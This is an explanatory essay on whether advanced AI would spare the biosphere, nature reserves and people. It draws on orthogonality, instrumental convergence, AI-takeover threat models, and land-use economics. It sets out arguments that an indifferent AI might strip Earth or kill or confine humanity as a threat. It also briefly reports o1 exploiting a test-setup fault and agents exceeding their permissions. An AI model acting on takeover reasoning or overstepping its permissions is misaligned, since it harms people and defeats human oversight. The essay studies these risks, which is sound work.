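# Would advanced AI have reason to preserve the biosphere, nature reserves or human welfare?

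## The question and the concepts it needs

Since the 2000s, researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have debated what very capable AI systems would do with the Earth. Most of the debate concerns human survival, but the same question applies to forests, oceans and other species. If AI systems ran most of the economy, or held power outright, would they have any reason to leave ecosystems and people intact?

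A forest, a national park and a city all sit on land that receives sunlight, and all contain matter that a sufficiently advanced industry could turn into something else. Different things protect them today. The forest may stand because nobody can make enough money by clearing it. The park stands because a law forbids building there and somebody enforces it. The city stands because its inhabitants own it and would resist anyone who came to remove them. The question is what would stop an economy of machines from putting solar panels, mines and factories on any of these sites if it could do so at a profit.

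### What there is to preserve

The biosphere is all living things on Earth and the flows of energy and matter that sustain them. A nature reserve is an area kept from economic use by law, custom or the choice of whoever controls it. Human welfare is how well people's lives go, not only whether they are alive.

An AI could preserve the biosphere, nature reserves or human welfare without preserving the other two. It could feed and house everybody well on a planet of solar panels and food factories, with hardly any wild species left. It could also keep a sample of each ecosystem in a reserve and use up the rest of the biosphere. An AI that valued wilderness for its own sake might decide that people were the main threat to it.

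Leaving a nature reserve untouched would not be enough to preserve it. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, points out that an AI could end all life on Earth without touching any of it, by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors and letting the planet freeze. Such a structure is usually called a Dyson swarm, a hypothetical cloud of collectors that captures most of the Sun's light.

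"Not destroyed" is also a much weaker condition than "looked after". In the comments under his post, Soares says he isn't confidently ruling out that humanity gets a small future on a spare asteroid or in a zoo that aliens keep, but he doesn't think it matters much next to losing the rest of the universe. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disagrees with him there about the odds of survival, also says he cares about a flourishing civilisation, not only whether people literally die. Looking after something can also change it beyond recognition. Soares notes that humans who set out to preserve the environment might well re-engineer it to end wild animals' suffering or to suit human taste. An AI that cared about people in the same way might end up with a facsimile of humanity.

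### Final values and instrumental reasons

A final value is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it serves another goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, gives the example of an umbrella. He has an instrumental reason to put it up if he wants to stay dry and the umbrella works, but not if it is full of holes or he would rather get wet.

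That fragility matters for anything whose survival depends on being useful. Horses are the standard example. Their numbers fell steeply once people had cars and the instrumental reason for keeping them went away. Soares observes that the ones still around are there because some humans like horses, which is a final value.

An indifferent AI is one whose goals give no weight, for or against, to whether living things survive. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, give this a precise form. They divide the universe into regions and let the agent's total utility (a number that ranks outcomes from worse to better) be the sum of what it gets from the state of each region:

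U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is constant, meaning that Uᵢ(s) = Uᵢ(s′) for any two states s and s′ that the region could be in. If region i is the land under the forest, then trees, ash and solar panels there all add the same amount to the total. The agent therefore acts in the region only to gain resources for use elsewhere.

The same notation covers slight caring, which is a final value so weak that an agent would spend only a minute share of its resources on it. Here Uᵢ varies, but the gap between its highest and lowest values is tiny compared with what is at stake in other regions. Much of the disagreement about AI and human survival is about whether that gap would be exactly zero.

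### Can intelligence alone supply the caring?

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that nobody can count on a mind clever enough to run the world coming to value life just by understanding it. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. His examples of possible goals include counting the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island, and calculating the decimals of pi forever.

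Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could hold even if there are objective moral facts that would move anyone who fully grasped them to act on them. A system could still plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty is needed to grasp those facts. He allows a few exceptions in extreme cases. A system with very little intelligence may be unable to have very complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

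The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely they are. It is compatible with engineers building an AI that values coral reefs. Bostrom says that deliberate effort may make it possible to build a system that values human welfare, though he thinks one that cares only about calculating pi is probably easier to build. The thesis therefore implies that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that an AI will value nature or human welfare, but it doesn't show that any actual AI would be indifferent to them.

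### Why so many goals lead to the same resources

The second idea, instrumental convergence, is that most goals are easier to achieve with more resources, so agents with very different goals may still seek the same land and energy. Steve Omohundro gave the argument its first influential form. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings in 2008, Omohundro (2007) described tendencies, including acquiring resources, that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would resist being switched off, because it can't play chess while it is off, and it would seek space, time, free energy and matter without any built-in concern for whom it hurt in getting them.

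Bostrom restated this as the instrumental convergence thesis and returned to the subject in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and notes that nearly everyone has reason to file a tax return without having a drive to do so. He also argues that modest goals offer less protection than one would expect. An AI whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep gathering resources to recheck the count, as long as this didn't interfere with its goals.

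Sharadin sets out the argument as two premises and a conclusion. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal. Therefore almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire them. Sharadin accepts the first premise and disputes the second. He says everything depends on what it means to "promote" a goal, and he argues that neither of the leading philosophical accounts (one in terms of probability, the other in terms of how an action fits a goal) supports the alarming conclusion. He also notes that philosophers have mostly used arguments of this kind to reach cheerful conclusions. On a common reading of Kant, for example, everyone has reason to want a world in which people help each other, because everyone will sometimes need help whatever their goals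 are.

If Bostrom's version is sound, the AI has a reason to take the forest, but other reasons could outweigh it. Most of the remaining dispute is about whether any would, and which ones.

### "Made out of atoms"

The best-known sentence in the debate comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and persistent writer on AI risk. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), he wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves people, who are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The draft dates from August 2006, and the chapter was published in 2008 in a volume on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. The surrounding passage is about an AI with molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom. Such an AI could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, which would kill everyone unless it chose the arrangement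 with living things in mind.

Taken literally, the remark is a bit weak, because a human body is only some tens of kilograms of very common elements. Later versions put less emphasis on the body's atoms. Muehlhauser and Bostrom, in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, quote the line just after saying that a superintelligent machine would want the resources people depend on, which would include farmland, water and sunlight. In a restatement that the economist Caplan (2016) reproduced in order to answer it, Yudkowsky says that leaving you alive represents an opportunity cost, which is what an agent gives up by leaving a resource unused. This is the clearest version, and it applies as much to a national park as to a person.

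### When a desert becomes a resource

Opportunity cost depends on what the agent can do. A weak system gives up nothing by ignoring the Sahara or the floor of the Pacific, because it could do nothing with either. Bostrom argues that a resource's value depends on its uses, which depend on the available technology. He adds that agents without efficient ways to acquire resources, or to turn raw matter into useful infrastructure, may often find expansion not worth the investment.

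Good behaviour by weak AI systems is little evidence that strong ones will behave well. A machine that leaves the ocean floor alone may be respecting it, or may have no way to mine it. This could change quickly in an industrial expansion, a rapid growth of automated mines, factories and power plants that can build more of themselves. Land that was worthless to the machines one year could be a building site soon after.

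But the same principle could also give an AI reason to preserve nature. Legal Planet's *Do Androids Dream of Endangered Sheep?*, a self-described speculative post on an environmental law blog, uses the example of oil, which became far more valuable when people learned to run engines on it instead of only making kerosene for lamps. By analogy, data should become more valuable to a mind that is better at analysing it, and a jungle or a coral reef holds an enormous amount of data in its DNA and in the interactions of its species. Growing ability therefore raises the value of the ground under the forest and may also raise the value of the forest, but the general argument doesn't settle which rises faster.

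### Two settings

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain effectively all power against the wishes of the people who built them. The law then protects the park only if the AI chooses to honour it. In the other setting, AI systems do most of the work but operate within human law and markets, so land still has owners and prices, and courts still function. Even a wholly indifferent AI would then keep out of the park, as long as it would lose more by trespassing than it would gain from the site.

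Omohundro, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Soares write mainly about very powerful, unconstrained AI, and estimates of whether humanity would survive usually assume a takeover as well. The economics of farmland, zoning and protected areas applies to the lawful setting, as does land sparing, the policy of concentrating production on little land so that the rest can be left to nature (the alternative, land sharing, mixes the two). The physical limits on how far industry could spread, and what would be given up by leaving the Earth untouched by it, matter in both settings.

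In the lawful setting, forests could be lost even if machines do not rebel. If people still own a forest, they can order it cleared, and an economy with high demand for sites would offer them a great deal of money to do so.

It may also be less stable than it looks. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude from their model that an agent will trade and cooperate only while doing so gains it more than taking things by force or other means would. They think it reasonable to expect trade from a machine that is not much more powerful than the human race. An indifferent agent more powerful than that would need some other reason to respect property. Bostrom warns that convergent reasons work differently for an agent facing others of similar power. Christiano thinks the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover is a conflict among AI systems in which each must grab resources fast or lose.

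### Four kinds of reason to spare living things

The simplest consideration is that an AI would give up little by leaving the Earth alone, because the Earth is a very small part of the matter and energy within reach of a spacefaring economy. This isn't a reason by itself. Soares objects that an indifferent AI has no need to choose between the Sun and the biosphere when it can harvest both. The small sacrifice matters if stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yields, or if the AI has some other reason, however weak, to preserve it. The size of the sacrifice also depends on the AI's discount rate, which is how much less it values a gain for each year of delay. An impatient AI might refuse to slow down to keep the planet habitable, even if waiting would barely reduce what it eventually gained.

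If an AI wants people or wild places to exist for their own sake, the argument from indifference doesn't apply to it. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the goals its makers intend. Christiano answers that minds form preferences messily and that there are many plausible ways to care a little about the civilisation that created you. Because preservation would take so few resources, he argues, even a tiny preference would decide the matter, though a slight dislike of humans would be decisive too.

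An AI could have reason to preserve people and ecosystems because they are useful to it, even if it doesn't care about them. People might serve as workers or trading partners, and ecosystems as sources of chemicals and knowledge. Legal Planet suggests that an AI that relied on human workers would want to limit the pollution that makes them ill. The worry is that people could stop being useful, as horses did when machines replaced them. Soares argues that a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with you once it could rearrange your atoms into a better trading partner.

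Finally, other powerful agents, such as rival AI systems or distant civilisations, might want living things spared and be able to reward or punish the AI accordingly. Bostrom raises the stranger possibility that a superintelligence would suspect it was living in a simulation run by another superintelligence, and would adjust its conduct to its guesses about what kind of simulation it was. It is also uncertain what such agents would reward. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would record people's brain states and sell them to aliens, which would preserve something of humanity but not necessarily the biosphere.

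## Why an AI indifferent to life would use up the biosphere

The argument that an indifferent AI would use up the biosphere needs five premises:

1. The AI gives no weight to whether living things survive.
2. However much it already has, more resources would serve its goals better.
3. Living things contain resources the AI could use, or stand on them.
4. Taking those resources costs the AI less than it gains, even after counting whatever use the living things were to it.
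5. No other agent gives it a strong enough reason to hold back.

If all five premises are true and the AI does whatever best serves its goals, it takes the resources and the living things die. If premise 2 is false, an AI that already has enough has no reason to clear another forest. Premise 5 is false as long as people can enforce their property rights.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares defends the conditional claim that "if the AI is utterly indifferent to us, then it kills us". He acknowledges in the comments that this doesn't show AI will probably kill everyone, which would also require that AI be unlikely to care about people at all. He believes this too, but the post assumes premise 1 without arguing for it. Carl Shulman, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objects in the same thread that even an indifferent AI might keep people for trade or science, or because it was unsure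 how other powerful beings would react. His objections bear on premises 4 and 5, so the conditional depends on more than indifference.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares come closest to proving that an AI indifferent to life would use up the biosphere. They define a "cheap lunch" as a plan for one region that gives back whatever resources it borrows and at some point yields extra. Their example is solar panels, which take a lot of energy to make but later generate more. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there would let it achieve more elsewhere than it could with nothing from that region. Then all of its best plans extract resources from the region. This still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose by changing the region.

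An agent that extracts something from a region need not use up everything in it. Their toy world, the Bit Universe, shows when it would. Each region is a row of bits set to 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently scrambles it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. If those regions start with at least as many 0s as the neglected region has bits, the agent burns all of the neglected region's bits, or all but one. This loss depends on the agent having enough uses for the energy, which is the toy world's version of premise 2.

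The agent also changes the regions it values, burning nearly every bit there or setting it to 1. An AI with a simple idea of what makes a good forest might remake every forest to match.

### Why not mine the asteroids instead?

Perhaps the most common objection is that space holds so much matter and energy that nobody powerful would bother with the Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares respond to people who make this objection, including the physicist Frank Tipler. They grant that it may be easier to cool computers in space and to set up solar panels in the asteroid belt. But an AI can mine both space and the Earth, so the Earth is safe only if stripping it would take more resources than it yields. Already having plenty isn't a reason to leave something behind. Yudkowsky compares this to Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, which gives him no reason to hand you $77.

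This is right about the long run, but at any given moment an AI has only so many machines, and it would put each one where it yields the most. The theorem allows for this, since a cheap lunch counts only if it uses resources that the plan for the other regions leaves unused. If every factory were more productive in the asteroid belt, the AI could leave the Earth for later. The delay would probably be short if factories can build more factories. There might be no delay at all, because the AI would start out on Earth, next to existing mines and power stations, and would have to build its way to the asteroids from here.

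The same argument applies for people who care more about nature than about humanity. An AI that wiped out humanity would remain afterwards and compete with plants for sunlight and atoms, much more effectively than they can. Nuclear war or runaway warming would leave no such competitor, and many of these people take comfort in thinking that forests would eventually grow back over the cities. In the extreme case, the AI would take the planet apart. Beneath every square metre of the Earth's surface are roughly 12 million tonnes of rock and metal, which self-replicating mines could in principle lift into space and turn into solar collectors.

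By comparison, the average square metre of land carries about six kilograms of plant matter, not counting water, so the biosphere is hardly worth collecting as raw material.

### What the biosphere is worth as fuel

An AI indifferent to life might still burn the biosphere for energy. Soares says that burning a square metre of it yields about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls there in a day, though he warns that he is quoting this from memory and hasn't done the calculation for years. He thinks the extra energy matters because it would help the AI develop faster and send out its probes earlier, and so reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range.

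Benson-Tilsen and Soares, citing a 2000 paper by Robert Freitas, who writes on nanotechnology, put sunlight at around 10⁷ joules per square metre per day and the chemical energy in biomass at around 10⁸ joules per average square metre of land. On these figures, the biomass holds as much energy as ten days of sunlight, but both are rounded to the nearest power of ten, so the true number could easily be three days or thirty.

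A rough calculation from global totals narrows it down. The usual estimate is that the world's plants, which make up most of the biosphere by mass, contain about 450 billion tonnes of carbon. Dry plant matter is about half carbon and releases around 20 million joules per kilogram when it burns, so each kilogram of carbon stands for about 40 million joules:

4.5 × 10¹⁴ kg × 4 × 10⁷ J/kg ≈ 1.8 × 10²² J

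The Earth has about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ square metres of land, so the energy comes to 1.2 × 10⁸ joules per square metre. Sunlight at ground level averages about 180 watts per square metre over day and night, or 1.6 × 10⁷ joules a day. The energy therefore equals a little under eight days of sunlight, so Soares's recollection was roughly right.

But plants can be burned only once, and burning all of them would release only about as much energy as the land receives from the Sun in a week. Solar panels turn about a fifth of the light into electricity, and power stations turn a bit more than a third of the heat into electricity, so panels covering the land would take around two weeks to generate as much electricity as burning the plants. Panels in place of dense rainforest would take longer, because it holds several times as much energy per square metre as the average for land. The Sun as a whole gives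 off as much energy in about 50 microseconds as burning every plant on Earth would release.

The lasting value is therefore in the land and the sunlight, so an indifferent AI would have little reason to collect trees and animals as fuel, and it could ignore them wherever it had no use for the site. A forest would die because a solar farm replaced it, or because something in space blocked the light. Christiano, in his comments on the post, calls the energy in the biosphere a rounding error next to the time an AI would lose by keeping the planet livable. He also finds it much more plausible that the by-products of rapid industrialisation would wreck the climate than that a Dyson swarm would freeze the Earth. In that case, an AI could destroy the forest through carelessness, without wanting anything from it.

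### People as a threat

Soares also has an argument that doesn't depend on resources. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be able to challenge the first. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill everyone than to make all of its infrastructure robust against whatever humanity produced next, or to run a surveillance system that could catch every attempt while clever people did their best to subvert it.

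Shulman replies that guarding people would take few resources. An AI could assign several superintelligent police to every living person, and he reckons that they would use little energy compared with the person's metabolism, which uses about 100 watts. The same police could also look after the people's habitat and control its machinery. They wouldn't need special technology, because an AI society would already be using the same secure software and robots everywhere else. Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could bring the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion with much less than a trillionth of its resources.

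Both replies describe an AI that has already taken control. A weaker system that is still trying to take over may not have the resources to police people, and Christiano agrees that killing most of them might then be the easiest way to prevail. The threat argument is strongest during the takeover, which might be short, but extinction in that time would still be permanent.

The threat argument also applies only to people, since other species can't train neural networks. An AI acting on this motive alone would have reason to kill or confine humanity but could leave most other species alive, unless its weapons killed them too. Shulman's alternative keeps people alive, but under permanent guard and without control of their own technology, so it gives more reason to expect human survival than human welfare.

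### Would any amount be enough?

Premise 2 is harder to defend than it looks. Many people stop working once they have enough money, and an AI might similarly stop after taking a few gigawatts of sunlight.

Yudkowsky first points to commercial incentives. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call that a failure and build another. AI companies want systems that can cure cancer and do new engineering, and he argues that training a system on harder and harder problems makes it more tenacious by default.

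Yudkowsky's example is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The testers asked the model to break into some software and retrieve hidden text, but a fault in the test set-up had kept the software from starting. The model scanned the network, found a second fault that let it start the software, and made the software print the text. Yudkowsky compares this to Stockfish, a chess program that defends its pawns tenaciously because it searches for winning moves, without anything like human passion.

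In 2025 and 2026, developers reported AI agents that worked on a task for hours, found ways round obstacles and sometimes exceeded their permissions. This supports Yudkowsky on tenacity, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI would seek unlimited resources. A system can work relentlessly to get one piece of text from one computer and then have no use for a second computer. Tenacity threatens the biosphere when the goal is also open-ended. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recall an example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, in which a machine consumes the Earth to build supercomputers that search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, because more computing power would always help the search.

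Yudkowsky's second answer is that a single open-ended goal is enough. Training might leave an AI with a hundred different wants. Even if ninety-nine are easy to satisfy, the AI has a reason to surround the Sun if a bit more energy would always satisfy the last one slightly better. This holds only if none of the other ninety-nine conflicts with surrounding the Sun, and a want such as "don't take what belongs to someone else" would conflict with it.

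Engineers could try to build an AI that settles for a good enough result, a kind of agent the economist Herbert Simon described in 1956. Such an agent, called a satisficer, carries out any plan that passes a set threshold, whereas a maximiser looks for the best plan it can find. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that satisficing would be safe, because a satisficer could be sure of passing the threshold by building a powerful maximiser to do the work. Yudkowsky makes the same point with the example of a lazy person who can create hard-working genies, since using them might take the least effort.

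I would be wrong to call this a proof of danger, though, since a satisficer has no preference among the plans that pass.

The AI might build a maximiser, but it has many other options, and whether it chooses this one depends on the order in which it considers them. A modest plan would often be easier.

An AI could also care about how it gets things done. Cotton-Barratt (2024) argues in *Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes* that most possible goals concern process as well as outcomes, because there are many more ways to specify a goal when process can matter. He expects people to try to give AI systems such goals. If they fail, he thinks the likely result is an AI with the wrong preferences about process rather than none. An AI that cared only about outcomes would probably come from someone's deliberate choice or from an AI that rewrote itself.

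Rules of conduct matter because an AI that is indifferent to a forest could still refuse to clear it without the owner's permission. This protection is only partial, because some rules, such as a rule against lying, have no bearing on forests.

Cotton-Barratt also considers an opposing evolutionary argument, that the systems that end up with the most power will tend to be the ones that sought it. He thinks this argument could fail if other agents punish power-seeking, so that it stops being the best route to power. It could also fail if one system wins outright, because its goals would then face little competitive pressure.

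### What philosophers dispute

Several philosophers have criticized the more general claim that almost any goal gives an AI reason to take as much as it can. Sharadin objects that the claim leaves out a comparison. He argues that, on the best probabilistic account of promotion, an action promotes a goal only relative to some alternative. For almost any goal, taking extreme amounts of resources is better than taking none, but this is dangerous only if an AI has to choose between everything and nothing, which he says you could prevent by guaranteeing AI systems a basic income. The worrying claim, that extreme amounts are better than moderate ones, is false for many goals. For example, a million dollars is no better than one dollar if you want to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now.

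Nobody is going to build a superintelligence to buy gum, and companies have goals that could require far more resources, such as curing diseases. But this reply depends on what people actually build, and the original argument was supposed to hold whatever the AI wanted.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the claim with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, draws her desires at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices she is more likely to make than chance. He finds that she is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that leave her more options later. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources. If all she wants is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources would delay her. He also points out that something can be useful to have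 without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take.

Gallow's result is less reassuring about the biosphere than it seems. An agent with random desires about every possible state of the world is almost never indifferent to a forest, and is as likely to prefer it burned as standing. An indifferent AI is a special case because all its desires concern other things. The result therefore weakens the claim that nearly all goals lead to grabbing resources, but has little effect on Soares's conditional.

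Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the conditional plausible but not especially new. He says he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. But he objects to extending the argument to agents that do care. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without obliterating all their competitors. Both examples rely on denying premise 1.

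Thorstad also notes that in the Bit Universe somebody has to set how much the agent values each region. Designers could give the human region a large weight, and resources would then flow into it. This is a weaker safeguard than he implies, because the agent still rewrites almost every bit in a region it values. The weight helps the inhabitants only if the agent's idea of a good region is close to theirs. He also suggests other fixes, such as having an AI value an action less the more likely people are to judge it catastrophic.

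An AI's goals might also change. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, which is hard to reconcile with Gallow's second bias. If they are right, an indifferent AI could come to value forests before it had cleared them all, but an AI that already valued forests could also stop valuing them.

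Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the original idea. He gives several formal definitions of power and shows that each kind is, to some degree, useful for most goals. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which he admits is a substantial assumption. But no such measure of power can rank every pair of options. For example, whether an AI would gain more power from a forest's land or from its owner's cooperation may depend on what the AI wants. Tarsney finds that the idea predicts behaviour better for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An AI in the middle of a takeover is such an agent, and if it succeeds, there may be nobody left who can make premise 5 false.

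## How much land farming and industry leave alone today, and why

Human beings seem to be a counterexample to the argument that a powerful agent uses up whatever it doesn't value. People are the dominant species, want more of nearly everything, care about nature unevenly, and have the machinery to clear land. Yet farms and buildings take up only about two-fifths of the land outside Antarctica, and the middle of Greenland is almost untouched. If people leave this much land alone, an economy of machines might too.

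According to Our World in Data's *Half of the world's habitable land is used for agriculture* (2024), livestock and their feed take up 80% of all farmland, yet meat, dairy and farmed fish supply only 17% of the world's calories and 38% of its protein. Because an AI doesn't eat, a machine economy would have no use of its own for pasture and could conceivably produce more than today's economy on less land.

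How reassuring this is depends on why the land has been left alone. Land that people can't yet use profitably may look the same today as land they have chosen to protect, but it is more likely to be used once that changes.

### What covers the land

The areas below are for 2023 and come from *Land statistics 2001–2023. Global, regional and country trends* (2025), by the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). FAO's total leaves out Antarctica.

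| Land | Million km² | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crops | 16 | 12% |
| Permanent meadows and pasture | 32 | 25% |
| Forest | 40.5 | 31% |
| Everything else (desert, ice, bare ground, buildings) | 41.5 | 32% |

The last row combines land that almost nobody wants with the most expensive land in the world. Our World in Data counts the empty land separately. Glaciers cover about 10% of all land, and deserts and other barren ground cover another 14%. It calls the rest habitable, and farms occupy 44% of that, up from less than 4% a thousand years ago.

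Buildings take up little land. In *Global extent and change in human modification of terrestrial ecosystems*, Theobald, Oakleaf and colleagues (2025) identified the human activity that puts the most pressure on each area of land outside Antarctica. Farming was the main pressure on 47% of the land, and towns and other built-up areas were the main pressure on only 1.6%.

### How much land people barely use

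These categories are a poor guide to how heavily people use a place. Land classed as forest may be a timber plantation, and land classed as pasture may be steppe that a few herders pass through. *Global human influence maps reveal clear opportunities* (Riggio, Baillie and colleagues, 2020) compared four maps that try to measure human influence directly, from data such as population, crops, roads and lights at night. Excluding permanent ice, the maps classed 48% to 56% of the land as "low influence" and 20% to 34% as "very low".

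The four maps agree more on how much land has low human influence than on where that land is. All four put the same 35% of the land in the low class, but only the same 13% in the very low class. One map shows no human influence on about 19% of the land, and another on about 5%.

Most of the lightly used land is cold or dry. Tundra and boreal forest, the belt of conifers across the far north, are the only two major ecosystem types where most of the maps show very low human influence on at least half of the area. That share is below 1% in temperate grassland and tropical dry forest. The main exception is a large part of the Amazon basin, which is warm and wet.

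Theobald and colleagues have a newer map, for about 2022, that looks much more cheerful. It puts 43% of the land at very low modification, 27% at low, 20% at moderate and 10% at high. They score each activity by multiplying the share of the ground it covers by how intensive it is:

H = F × I

Land wholly under pasture scores 0.30 and land wholly under housing 0.85. The scores for all activities are combined into one number between 0 (wild) and 1 (completely modified), and anything below 0.01 counts as very low.

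An earlier map from the same line of work, with the same cut-off, put only 20% of the land in that class. Most of the difference must come from the method, since the area did not double in six years. The newer map has finer resolution and locates grazing land differently. By the new method, the average score rose from 0.088 in 1990 to 0.103 in 2020, and pressure increased on 31 million square kilometres.

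So nobody should rely heavily on a figure like 43%, but the geographic pattern is more dependable. People have moved into places where a lot grows and left alone those where little does. On the 2022 map, tundra scores about 0.005 on average and temperate broadleaf forest 0.28, roughly sixty times as much.

### Lightly used land is not intact land

Riggio and colleagues warn that satellite images show fields and roads but largely miss hunting and firewood gathering. A forest can therefore look intact from above even after people have shot most of its large animals.

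The maps don't show how little of the world's mammal biomass is wild. In *The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023), Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated that wild land mammals together weigh about 20 million tonnes and wild marine mammals about 40 million. Livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes and people about 390 million, so wild mammals make up roughly a twentieth of the total.

The estimate for wild land mammals is uncertain, with a range of 13 to 38 million tonnes, and Santini and colleagues have disputed it. They used local population densities instead and estimated 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, call the populations this implies unreasonably high and point out that ten species account for about 85% of the weight. The dispute hardly matters here, because even 55 million tonnes is less than a tenth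 of the weight of livestock.

According to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), wild mammals had a total weight of about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly the same as people and their domestic mammals together. People and domestic mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Nature Asia's *Human movement surpasses that of all land animals* (2025) reports that the total weight of wild mammals has fallen by more than half since 1850, and that of marine mammals by around 70%.

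The marine figure is a problem for the counterargument because an area can stay free of farms and factories and still lose whatever in it is worth selling. Nobody farmed the open ocean or built on it, but whalers took the whales.

Plant growth is another measure, since nearly every land animal depends on it. Riggio and colleagues, citing Krausmann, say that people now consume a quarter of net primary productivity, which is what plants produce beyond their own needs. Farms take much of that quarter, and they are on the better land.

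Much of the "untouched" land also has a long human history. *Functional saturation of Earth's habitable domains* describes how land use has transformed most ecosystems on land over more than 10,000 years. Theobald and colleagues leave traditional practices such as shifting cultivation and hunting off their map because these have often been compatible with a rich variety of species. People therefore live on some of the land with very low scores.

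*Three global conditions for biodiversity conservation and sustainable use* divides the world's land into cities and farms, shared landscapes, and large wild areas. The large wild areas make up 27% of all land but contain 44% of the land that Indigenous peoples manage or own. This overlap is encouraging because it means people can live in a place for a very long time without ruining it. But it is poor evidence of what survives industry, since much of this land has had little industry so far.

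### Why anyone leaves land alone

Farming and industry leave land alone because using it wouldn't be profitable, because a law forbids it, or because whoever controls it likes it as it is. These reasons overlap in practice, since such a law usually starts with people who like a place and is easier to pass when nobody stands to lose much money.

The law protects a fair amount of land and sea. In August 2026, Protected Planet's *Discover the world's protected and conserved areas*, which draws on submissions from governments, landowners and others, listed 17.36% of land and inland waters and 9.81% of the sea as protected. Including other areas managed in ways that also conserve nature, the totals were 18.45% and 10.03%. Coverage is lowest on the high seas, which lie beyond any country's jurisdiction and make up more than 60% of the ocean's surface. Protected and conserved areas cover only 1.66%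 of them, according to IUCN, the International Union for Conservation of Nature.

Legally protected land can also be poorly protected in practice. Protected Planet (2024) found that only 8.52% of land is both protected and connected, so animals can't easily move between many reserves. It also found too little data to judge how well governments run their reserves. Some reserves also need constant work. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, a commentary on a scenario in which 99% of the world becomes preserves, points out that even Yosemite needs people to maintain its paths and manage its wildlife.

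Legal protection can't be the main reason so much land is lightly used, because protected areas cover only about a sixth of the land, while the low-influence class covers about half. Even for the large wild areas, *Three global conditions* gives a protected share of only 24.4%. Those areas hold 0.1% of the world's people and produce 0.3% of its food calories. Indigenous owners who want to keep the land as it is must be part of the reason the other three-quarters is still wild, but most of it is probably left alone because it is too cold, dry, steep or remote to be worth using.

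### The margin of cultivation

Economists call the poorest land that is still worth working the margin of cultivation, an idea that goes back to David Ricardo's writing on rent in 1817. Say a plot yields y tonnes of wheat a year, a tonne sells for p dollars, and working the plot costs c dollars a year. Somebody will farm it if

p × y > c

which means that the yield has to be more than c/p.

Suppose five plots of equal size yield 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.2 tonnes of wheat. Wheat sells for $200 a tonne, and working any of the plots costs $300. The margin, where a plot breaks even, is 1.5 tonnes, so farmers use only the best three plots. Farming the fourth would bring in $200 at a loss of $100, so it stays wild, although nobody protects it or cares about it.

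Now suppose that better machines halve the cost to $150. The margin drops to 0.75 tonnes, and the fourth plot becomes worth farming. Doubling the price of wheat instead would have the same effect. The worst plot is much further from being worth farming, since its whole harvest sells for $40. Costs would have to fall by 87% from the original $300, or the price rise to seven and a half times its original level. The model allows either change, and the plot would then be farmed even if no one's attitude to nature had changed.

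The cost c includes what the workers and machines could have earned elsewhere, so an industrial expansion would lower c by making machines plentiful.

The yield also depends on what you are trying to produce. The Thar Desert in north-western India is poor land for wheat, and for most of history people used it mainly for grazing. It now holds the Bhadla Solar Park, which covers about 56 square kilometres and can generate more than two gigawatts in full sun. The desert became attractive for solar power because panels got roughly 90% cheaper during the 2010s, and the cloudless skies that leave it too dry for most crops give panels plenty of sun.

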